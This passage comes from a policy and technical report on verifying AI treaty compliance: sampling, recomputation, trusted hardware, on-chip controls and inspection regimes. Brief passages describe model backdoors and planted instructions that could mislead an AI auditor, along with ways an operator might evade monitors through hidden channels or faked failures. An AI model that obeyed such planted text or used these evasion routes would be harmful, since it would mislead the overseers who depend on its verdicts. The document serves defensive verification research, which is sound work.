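If a share *f* of the records is false, a verifier who checks *n* random records finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% false and 300 samples, as in the chip count, that is about 95%. With 0.1% false, 300 samples give only 26%, and the verifier needs about 3,000 for 95%. The sample size needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the share one wants to detect.

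| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

As in the chip count, the size of the site has almost no effect on the chance of detection, but that chance rises as samples accumulate. An owner who falsifies 0.1% of records and faces 300 checks a month has a 26% chance of being caught in the first month and 97% within a year.

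Rerunning a model's exchanges to check them takes little computation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Rerunning them takes about 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly an hour on one H100 at the speed that the MIRI draft assumes.

The formula assumes that the owner cannot predict or influence which records the verifier samples. Every piece of work must also leave a record, because a hidden job that sends nothing past the tap can never turn up in a sample. Finally, a false record must always fail the check. If the check catches only half of the false records, the verifier needs twice as many samples.

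The formula also gives every record equal weight. Sampling works well against an owner who has to cheat on a large scale, as in a long training run, but 3,000 samples would find a single dangerous answer among a billion harmless ones in only about three of every million audits. Even 0.1% of the computing at this site is the work of 100 chips, which could pass the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold in a few months. A verifier enforcing that limit would want to detect a share nearer 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 samples.

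Records from an honest operator can also fail a check. If equipment faults spoil one record in 10,000, a verifier that checks 3,000 records has about a one in four chance of finding at least one mismatch caused by a fault. The more records it checks, the more of these mismatches it has to explain.

### Why the same request can give two answers

Recomputation relies on the same model giving the same answer to the same request. In practice, the answers often differ slightly because of rounding. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

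An AI chip splits long sums into pieces and adds the pieces in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests it is processing together. Batch size changes from moment to moment as customers come and go. The order of addition slightly changes the total, which can sometimes make the model choose a different word and so change the rest of the answer.

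A verifier who accepts rounding differences as noise has to accept approximate matches. The owner could then blame rounding for a mismatch even if they had altered the software, slipped unreported requests into the batch or hidden a message in the choice of words. Statistical tests limit how much an owner could hide this way, but they can't reduce it to zero.

In the June 2026 preprint, Cankaya reports that most of the apparent noise isn't random. The experiments used two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, unmodified and with no special settings. They covered models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, typically with prompts of 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the batch size and the way the model was split across chips stayed the same. Two A100s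 (an older Nvidia chip) from different cloud companies also gave identical results.

The one real source of randomness was that some routines for compressed models let many parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. One compressed version of the Qwen 3 8B model gave varying results with such a routine switched on and repeatable results when a substitute replaced it. Cankaya says such routines have become rare in modern inference software.

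The preprint also shows that the verifier may not need the same chips as the owner. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips. For one main component of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program exactly predicted the results from the A100, L40, L40S and H100. It also matched all 71 million intermediate values of the more complicated attention component in a test at 4,000 tokens. Imitation is slow, but three server processors could handle the 3,200 sampled exchanges in a day, or about thirty with the tenfold allowance that Cankaya suggests. A pessimistic case with more samples and much longer texts would need about 2,750 processors.

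For this to work, the owner has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was split across chips and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it adds one whole number per step. An owner who reports all this can no longer blame rounding for a mismatch. The rounding errors also become evidence, because they differ if the owner used different software or a larger batch than it reported. Some newer software, including DeepSeek's, gives the same result at any batch size. That makes reruns simpler but removes this evidence of unreported requests, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement might require software whose results depend on batch size.

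These results come from one author and cover only Nvidia chips. The imitation program has handled only a small model of a simpler type than most frontier models. The experiments didn't cover training, where the software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Alternatives that give repeatable results exist, and Cankaya notes that some frontier developers already prefer them for their own reasons.

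So that a declared training run can be checked, the operator would save copies of the model's weights at intervals. The facility would start from one copy, train on the declared data and see whether it arrived at the next. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might fake copies that pass this test without doing the training, and that further tests are needed to catch them. The taps would also have to enclose the whole cluster or capture the very fast traffic between its chips.

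A zero-knowledge proof might eventually replace the sealed room. It lets the operator prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without showing anyone the data. One system that Cankaya cites took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 28 A100s could produce about 3,000 proofs a day, enough for useful sampling of small models. Recent governance studies have judged such proofs impractical for frontier training, but Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) dispute this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

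### Showing that a site only runs finished models

If an agreement forbids only frontier training, the verifier only needs to know that nobody is training a large model on the site, not what each customer asked. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* turns Scher and colleagues' suggestion of slow cables into a detailed design.

The owner would divide the site into pods, each just large enough to run the biggest existing model. Lucid Computing's example pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. Each pod's connection would carry at most 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second in each direction. A pod answering text requests at full speed takes in about 6 megabytes a second, and one working mostly on images takes in up to 60, so the limit should hardly affect a law-abiding operator.

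An operator who tried to train a model ten times larger than today's would notice the design's limits at once. The weights and the working numbers needed for training would fill the memory of at least 36 pods, which would have to keep exchanging results over the slow connections. The design also sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, so with a hundred pods, intermediate results meant for a particular one would reach it about once in a hundred tries.

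Lucid Computing estimates that such a training run would take at least 350 times as long as normal. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from an appendix that an AI research tool generated, and the company hasn't yet built the system or had anyone test it by attacking it. The estimate also depends on the limit on connection speed, so a connection ten times faster would reduce the slowdown to 35 times.

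The advantage is that the verifier never has to handle the owner's data or rerun anything. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* adds that a cable's capacity limits how much data can get out even if someone breaks the security protocols. The drawback for the owner is that the pods can only answer requests. If the model needs to search the web or run a program, a machine outside the pod has to do it. Training and fine-tuning would have to move elsewhere, and experimental work would become awkward.

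Slow connections do little to stop anyone training a model small enough to train inside one pod. At the training speed Lucid Computing assumes, a single rack would reach the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold in about 40 days without exchanging results with any other pod. If the finished model took up a terabyte, it could be sent out over the permitted connection in a little over two hours, and the design doesn't inspect outgoing data. Bandwidth limits therefore suit an agreement not to train models larger than today's, but would be a poor way to enforce the much lower MIRI ceiling.

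*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a more basic difference between inference and frontier training. A site can produce each answer from a finished model separately, because the answer depends on the fixed weights and that customer's request. The paper calls this property compartmentalization. Large training runs lack it because each update builds on earlier ones and draws on results from across the cluster. The paper proposes protocols by which a site could prove that its work is compartmentalized, without revealing confidential information and while continuing to serve customers. It argues that no site could pass while performing a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to cheat. This is a strong claim because it has to hold even for training methods not yet invented.

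*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives three thresholds for these checks. Its author would want at least one met before feeling confident that checking inference would slow training substantially. The first is evidence that accounts for more than 95% of the site's computation. The second is wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run keeps losing its progress. The third is recomputation precise enough to leave less than 0.01% of the outputs' capacity available for hidden messages. The author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

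Cankaya's system overview estimates that wiping one pod's working memory takes tens of minutes, so wiping it every few minutes would leave no time for work. Cankaya and colleagues cite a statistical method that leaves just under 0.5% of capacity unaccounted for, about fifty times the allowable share if the two percentages measure the same thing. Bit-exact recomputation could close that gap for inference, if it works on frontier models. Even the 95% threshold would leave 5,000 of this site's chips unaccounted for, and those could pass the Strict Threshold in under three days. The 95% threshold was meant to slow training substantially, which is easier than enforcing a ceiling as low as the Strict Threshold.

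### Certifying a safety test

Once the verifier knows which model the site is running, it may need to know whether that model passed a required test, such as one measuring how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes evaluation results among the claims a verification system should be able to support. The company doesn't want to hand over the model's weights to the auditor, who doesn't want to reveal the test questions because the company could train the model to answer them well.

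Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers secure computing, describes a "verifiable clean room" for this. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden from the machine's owner and issues a signed statement of what software it is running. The auditor supplies the test and the AI company supplies the model's weights. Both can check the signed statement to confirm that the enclave is running the program they agreed on. The auditor gets the results, but the weights never leave the enclave. Tinfoil worked on this with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, who was developing ways for outsiders to evaluate frontier models.

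An enclave is only as trustworthy as the chip that contains it, and a rival state may not trust the chip's maker. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the tests on separate chips that the verifier trusts. The verification facility could do this with the machines it already uses for recomputation.

A certificate also has to refer to the model that customers are using, because a company could submit a cautious model for testing and run a different one. Recomputation helps to check this, because the facility needs the exact weights to reproduce a sampled answer. It can hash those weights and compare the result with the hash on the certificate. If the company changes the model afterwards, even slightly, the hashes no longer match and the company has to test it again. This comparison would not detect a more capable model that is stored but not used.

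Even a genuine pass on the right model shows only what the model did with particular questions, instructions and tools. Another user might get it to do more by improving the software around it or training it further, which is one reason Cankaya wants operators to commit to their surrounding software as well as their weights. The model could also contain a backdoor, meaning that it behaves well until it receives a trigger the auditor doesn't know. Cankaya lists detecting backdoors as an open problem.

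A pass also doesn't show how people will use the model. In Cankaya's view, the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The hashes match and the rerun reproduces every word, so a person or an AI system has to read the sampled text and judge what it was for. Cankaya proposes that AI systems inside the verification facility do this reading and release only a short verdict. In one existing protocol, the AI auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The text it reads comes from the party under investigation, which could plant instructions in it to mislead the auditor. Cankaya also leaves open how well such auditors resist this.

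## Making equipment that both sides can trust

A network tap in a rival's data centre handles the operator's secrets and produces the verifier's evidence, so both sides have reason to distrust it. If the operator supplies the tap, the verifier will fear that the operator has rigged it to report compliance whatever the chips are doing, and if the verifier supplies it, the operator will fear that it is a spying device. Buying the tap from a neutral country only partly solves the problem, because either side's intelligence service could already have compromised the manufacturer.

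The verifier needs confidence that the device measures correctly and reports the true result, which arms-control specialists call authentication. The operator needs confidence that the device releases nothing else, which they call certification. Achieving one tends to undermine the other, because the operator will want to take the device apart and look for hidden transmitters before letting it near any secrets, and once the operator has had it unsupervised, the verifier can't be sure what is inside.

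In his system overview, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each party is a government working with all its domestic companies and neither trusts a chip made outside its own country, even after inspecting it. The problem is still manageable because both governments want to avoid getting caught. A state that cheats or spies in secret has to get past every layer of protection every time, while one that attacked openly could keep trying. However, a state can privately test attacks on copies of the equipment and then use only the ones that work.

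### What nuclear inspectors tried

In nuclear disarmament, a state may want to show that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon. A gamma-ray detector can help confirm this, but the full reading also reveals details of the weapon's design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the full reading, compares it with agreed limits inside a closed box and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

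From 1996 to 2002, under the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways for the agency to check plutonium from weapons without learning how the weapons worked. They planned to ask a few yes-or-no questions about each container, such as whether it held plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes was weapons-grade and whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Laboratories in both countries built prototypes, and Russian engineers demonstrated one in 2009 at Sarov, a nuclear weapons centre. But neither country put weapons material under the arrangement, so the equipment was never tested against a state with a reason to defeat it.

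The United Kingdom and Norway began working on the same problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping such a state to acquire them, so the British had a legal duty to keep secrets from their partners. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state taking a weapon apart, British staff played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The two countries also jointly designed an information barrier with a gamma-ray detector, simple electronics and a red or green light, so each side knew what the device should contain. They did not work out how inspectors could confirm that a particular unit still matched the design after the host had control of it.

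Random selection gives inspectors some assurance that the host hasn't altered the equipment. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units, one of which it has altered. The inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. They have a one in ten chance of using the altered unit; otherwise they dismantle it. If the host has altered two or more, the inspectors are certain to dismantle at least one. They need the duplicates because they can't take away the unit they used, which may still hold secret measurements. After the selection, the two sides keep the chosen unit under joint seals and cameras. This tamper-evident custody shows whether anyone has opened the unit since it was sealed, but not whether someone altered it earlier.

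All this assumes that an expert who dismantles an altered device will notice the alteration, which is doubtful with electronics. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the tiny quantities of other elements mixed into its silicon. The circuit layout stays the same, and Cankaya says even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. One response has been to use very old parts. A Princeton group built an information barrier around a 1970s processor, whose makers had no reason to plan for its use in warhead inspection.

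Cankaya concludes that in three decades of this work, researchers failed to build mutually trusted electronics for anything beyond extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. AI equipment is more demanding. A plutonium barrier only has to compare one measurement with a few limits, while a tap may have to process 100 gigabits a second. Just turning the light in the cable into bits requires a sophisticated chip, and it takes years to set up a supply of such chips that is secure enough for even one government.

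### Doing without a shared trusted chip

Cankaya therefore recommends that the field largely give up on building a processor that both sides can trust. In his design, each side uses processors that it trusts. The parts that both sides must trust contain no electronics that process information, so they are simple enough to inspect.

The most useful of these is an optical splitter, which copies the light in one fibre into two. The simplest kind is two glass strands fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. One-way links, called data diodes, are almost as simple. The sending end has a laser but no detector and the receiving end has a detector but no laser, so the receiver cannot reply. Either party can attach splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way. If thoroughly inspecting a component would destroy it, the parties can install components that staff can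 swap quickly, so that an inspector can choose one without warning and take it to a laboratory. This use of random selection comes from nuclear verification, but dismantling is much more likely to reveal an alteration when the components are pieces of glass.

With these parts, the operator can let the verifier's own tap read its traffic. A splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of the hashes to check. A malicious tap might still hide a message in the colour of the light or the timing of the pulses. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and retransmits it with a new laser, on its own schedule. The operator could change the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the tap for comparison.

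The gateway described by Cankaya and colleagues applies the same principle to the random numbers the two parties produce jointly. These numbers must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the site's connections. The combined result is random if at least one party's number is, so each party has to trust only its own machine.

The sealed room for rerunning sampled work is harder to protect, because the verifier's computers inside it handle the operator's models and customer data. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each with different hardware and software. All receive the same data through one-way links, and no result leaves until their answers match. The verifier can then trust the result because its own cluster confirmed it, and the operator can see that only the short agreed answer left the room.

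Some leaks remain. The verifier's machine could deliberately give a wrong answer, which would block the result and pass one bit of information to the outside. Cankaya suggests that the parties investigate if such faults exceed a set limit. At the gateway, an operator could send messages by faking equipment failures that cut off answers at chosen points. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine failures a day. If each fake failure carried 13 bits, the operator could send roughly a kilobit a day without exceeding that rate. Sending a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 17 million years, but a single fake failure could send the answer to a yes-or-no question.

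A more serious weakness is that different machines may share a flaw, because the arrangement depends on an attacker being unable to defeat them all at once. Cankaya cites an earlier prototype that compared results from thirty untrusted processors, but they were identical and sat on one programmable chip, so it didn't test whether different machines fail differently. He also leaves open how an alarm could reach the verifier securely if two machines disagreed. Somebody also has to guard the equipment during manufacture, delivery, installation and use. He suggests that the guards and inspectors work in teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

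### Functions built into the chip

Alternatively, the AI chips themselves could report where they are and what they are doing, or stop working when the owner breaks the rules. Some of the groundwork exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a data centre's chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. In this process, called attestation, the chip signs a statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. On Nvidia's H100, the manufacturer fixes the secret key into the silicon.

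Location reporting works by timing a chip's replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer, and using several servers narrows down the area. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another machine. It also works only while the chip is switched on, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that it gives limited visibility while chips are being shipped or stored.

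Usage reporting would have the chip count its own operations. The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest option, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and someone who can alter the chip's built-in software may be able to falsify the counts. A stronger design puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors every instruction and all the data going in or out. If someone breaks the enclosure, the second processor erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip.

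Remote disabling works through licences that expire. In one design, manufacturers would scatter thousands of security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and its circuit stops when the allowance runs out unless an authority has sent a new signed licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once designers add defences against attackers who read a key from the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. In a milder version, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal speed.

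Ansari sorts twenty hardware-related mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari based the ratings on published literature rather than new tests.

| Function | On chips already in use | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Possible in software, using the H100's security features | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong resistance to tampering |
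| Usage reporting | The H100 has counters, but owners may be able to falsify them | Requires R&D |
| Proving which program ran | Available commercially, but did not yet cover work spread across several chips | Near-term for commercial use; requires R&D for a treaty |
| Remote disabling | The built-in security blocks need new chips | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

The functions a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. A programme that began now would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

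How secure the functions have to be depends on who is attacking them. A company that wants to avoid reporting will mostly try to change the software, and existing protections can deal with much of that. A well-funded criminal group might measure the chip's power use or disrupt its voltage. A state could edit the circuits of individual chips with laboratory equipment, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, so it would do better to corrupt the design or the factory. That kind of sabotage is the hardest to find, and states are best placed to carry it out. Ansari argues that protections against states should aim to leave evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than to prevent it completely. This is reasonable, but someone then has to examine the chips, so a treaty that relied on these functions would still need inspectors.

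### The trouble with relying on one country's chips

On-chip functions are only as trustworthy as the company that makes the chip and the government that can pressure that company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, while American lawmakers were proposing location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. If American authorities could switch off the chips in a Chinese data centre, the United States would have leverage over much more than AI treaty compliance. Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist giving another country this power, and notes that the IAEA cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely.

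The imbalance also affects checks on the United States. An American-made meter on an American-owned chip gives China very little assurance, because the operator's own side made both. The United States has the same problem with Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre. On-chip reporting gives the verifier most confidence when the operator bought its chips from the verifier's country, but the operator also has most reason to object in that case.

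Some proposals would share control by requiring several governments to sign a licence before a large training run could start. Ansari rates this as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one government doesn't answer. The equipment's maker could also have left a secret way around the licence, which sharing control wouldn't reveal.

Time is another constraint. American export controls and proposals for built-in functions both rely on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, partly because China is investing heavily in its own industry. Ansari also cites a modelling study which found that very strict export controls can speed up such investment. By the time the functions are ready, the United States and its partners may no longer be able to put them in everyone's chips.

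Devices outside the chip avoid much of this. Each side can build its own, and they work with chips already installed, whoever made them. Cankaya wants a system that operators can add in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. But external devices detect only what passes through the cables or shows up in power readings, and they don't help with chips at undeclared sites. Location reporting built into a chip moves with it, so it could help find smuggled chips. On present evidence, external devices are the better choice for checking declared sites in rival countries. On-chip functions seem better suited to export control, or to a government regulating its own companies, where the authority doesn't need a hostile state to trust the chip.

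### Testing the equipment

The parts for external devices mostly exist, but engineers have done little to show that the complete systems would survive an attack. Two companies were working on this in 2026. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo, was building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo develops this equipment, so its confidence that verification is possible is not independent evidence.

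Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* may describe the more informative project. The company plans to install monitoring equipment on two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real work on its clusters. It wants to check claims about where the computing happens, how the operator uses the chips and which model it has loaded.

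On each server, an added circuit board starts up before the main computer, checks its built-in software and signs the power readings. Other equipment restricts and measures network traffic, and the chips' own security features report which model is running. A separate computer in the cluster compares all this with the operator's signed declaration and issues a receipt. Because the evidence comes from several sources, someone who breaks one part shouldn't be able to fake all of it. But some of it comes from Nvidia's security features, so a state that distrusts Nvidia would have to discount that part.

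The institute's red team, whose job is to break the system, writes its test plan without showing it to Lucid Computing. The team will try to replace built-in software, forge the chips' signed statements, falsify power readings, send data by hidden routes and tamper with the hardware. Before testing begins, the two organisations agree on publication rules, which require them to publish failures too. This is much better than a company testing its own product, and it addresses some of the operator's worries because the attacks include attempts to extract information.

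The targets include detecting any unauthorised change in the chips' location, detecting traffic above an agreed limit, and estimating computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%. With sixteen chips, a 10% error is less than two chips' worth of work. At a site with 100,000 chips, it is the work of 10,000, more than enough to exceed the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. Meeting the 10% target would be useful progress, but that accuracy would not be enough by itself to enforce a strict treaty.

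Lucid Computing planned the work over 18 months and appears not to have published any results yet. It says that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. It also cites a status report by Amodo that rates several parts of the field as not on track, including the security of the computers that rerun work and ways to confirm that taps are correctly installed. The report adds that red-teaming of recomputation has not started. In a smaller effort, Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find, though it does not guarantee them AI chips.

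A system that passes these tests will have resisted one European institute's red team. A rival government would want its own specialists to attack the system, and would probably trust it more if those specialists had helped to design it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification mechanisms may be a suitable area for cooperation.

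The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors include scholars from both the United States and China. They draw lessons from past cooperation and discuss how the two countries could pursue "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. They group the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. They are cautious about how soon these methods could be used, saying that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Neither government has committed to a joint programme.

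Rival countries have tested equipment together before an agreement depended on it. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo cites as a model, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty limiting such explosions in 1974 but had not ratified it, partly because of disputes over verification. They brought it into force in 1990 with new rules for measurement.

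For AI, it would probably be easiest to begin with the parts that both sides have to inspect anyway, such as splitters, one-way links and enclosures. These parts contain no secrets, and each country could keep making its own processors. Joint red-teaming would be more awkward, because a team that demonstrates its best attack also shows a rival how to use it.

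## Inspectors and their rights of entry

Inspectors have to install the taps, check the seals and count the chips, so even a treaty with excellent equipment needs rules about who may enter a building, how soon after a request, and what they may look at, copy or leave behind. Arms-control treaties contain such rules for missile factories and chemical plants, and the published drafts of an AI treaty borrow from them.

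### Four kinds of inspection

When a treaty takes effect, each state declares its sites, and an initial inspection establishes the starting figures by checking whether the buildings and chips match the declaration. In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would also accompany domestic officials moving chips into declared buildings, and could visit transport hubs and read the records. The treaty sets the timetable, so the host knows roughly when inspectors will come. The host can keep the data on its chips private, since the inspectors are there to count hardware. The initial inspection is also the natural time to install cameras, seals and taps.

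Routine inspections follow a schedule or a random draw, so a visit doesn't imply an accusation. They work best at short notice, which leaves the host no time to rearrange the building. The MIRI draft doesn't set a notice period, but it suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. If a state spread its chips over more sites than inspectors could monitor, the treaty's technical body could order the state to consolidate them.

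Resident inspectors stay at a site permanently. The best-known case comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, in case one carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount this in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. These inspectors didn't have to give notice, because they were already there, but Scher and colleagues note that they could not enter the vehicles or the factory.

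Inspectors can monitor missile production from the factory gate, because missiles have to leave the factory to be useful. A data centre can finish a forbidden model without anything passing through the gate, so the MIRI draft puts inspectors inside. Before a training run in the monitored band, the operator would have to give the treaty's staff access to all the code and training data. The staff would read them under supervision, with a log of what they opened. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. This kind of presence has domestic precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless federal inspectors are on site.

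A challenge inspection is an inspection of a site where someone suspects a violation, whether or not the host has declared the site. The MIRI draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets each member request an inspection of any location in another member's territory. Under the draft, a state with credible information would ask the Executive Council for an inspection. The Council's first members would be the United States and China. If the Council agreed by consensus, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from a member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting state would both have to approve the inspectors, who could give the Council only information relevant to the agreement. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

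The consensus rule is a serious weakness because the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, and those two territories matter most. A refusal would alarm the other side, but the draft sets no automatic penalty for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

The 24-hour limit also gives a host plenty of time to erase data, but not enough to empty a large building unnoticed. The host could clear a site with 1,000 H100s in that time unless someone was already watching, because its roughly 125 servers would fit in a few lorries. Resident inspectors at declared sites might help, since they would already be in the country.

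### A visit to a data centre

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says data-centre inspectors would make sure that chips aren't going missing and that nobody is carrying model weights out on thumb drives. He also wants the inspecting body to audit AI systems at the largest sites against safety and security standards.

Suppose four inspectors visit the site with 100,000 H100s from the earlier examples. They draw their sample of 300 chips after they arrive, so that the host can't prepare. The site has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, so the sampled chips are in almost 300 servers. If it takes five minutes to reach each chip and read its number, the sample takes 25 hours of work, or most of a working day for the team. Reading a printed number may mean shutting down a server and opening it. A chip can also report its number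 electronically, which is much quicker, but then the inspectors have to trust the chip's security features.

Inspectors would also have to check the monitoring equipment. They would compare the rooms with the floor plan, follow the cables from the servers to the gateway to look for a line that bypasses the tap, examine the seals, and collect the camera recordings. They might take one optical splitter away for laboratory tests and fit a replacement. In the verification facility, they would watch the host load the records that the verifier has challenged. At the exit, guards would search the staff for storage devices and the host's guards would search the inspectors, because a drive that holds a one-terabyte model fits in a pocket.

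An undeclared building would usually be simpler to inspect. Scher and colleagues say that anyone inside a large data centre can see at once what it is. If the building turns out to be something else, such as a hospital laundry, the inspectors can leave. If it is full of AI chips, the host has already broken the rule on declaring them, whatever they were used for.

### Which nuclear tools carry over

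The IAEA does much of its work away from the sites it inspects. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools the agency uses to judge whether a state is keeping its nuclear programme peaceful. For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent that could check AI computing or model development, then rated it on how hard it would be to build, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tried the tools on AI. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail.

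| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports of trade and other activity that states have no duty to declare | AI companies publish details of incidents, outside audits and attempts to make their models misbehave | Medium |
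| An itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the chips, servers, memory, network and cooling equipment at a data centre | Low |

The database rates highest because a research group could build it without anyone's permission. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining theirs. But it relies on public information, so it is unlikely to reveal a project that a government can keep secret. The hardware list rates low because no organisation has the power to demand one. If a treaty created such an organisation, the list would be one of the easier tools to introduce. The chip register in the MIRI draft is a version of it. The ratings are therefore a better guide to what researchers and companies could start now than to what a treaty should contain.

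Combining verification tools, as the IAEA does, may be more useful than any one of them. The agency compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings and information from other sources, so a false declaration has to be consistent with both to go undetected. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends similarly overlapping methods for AI, because no single method is foolproof.

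### Whose inspectors?

States that sign an arms-control treaty can inspect each other, create a new body to do it or use an existing one. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts how often states have chosen each option, using Uppsala's database of 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues also count 99 mechanisms, but in 33 treaties.) In agreements between two parties, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, the parties inspect each other under 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty does it under 26%, and an outside body does it under 21%.

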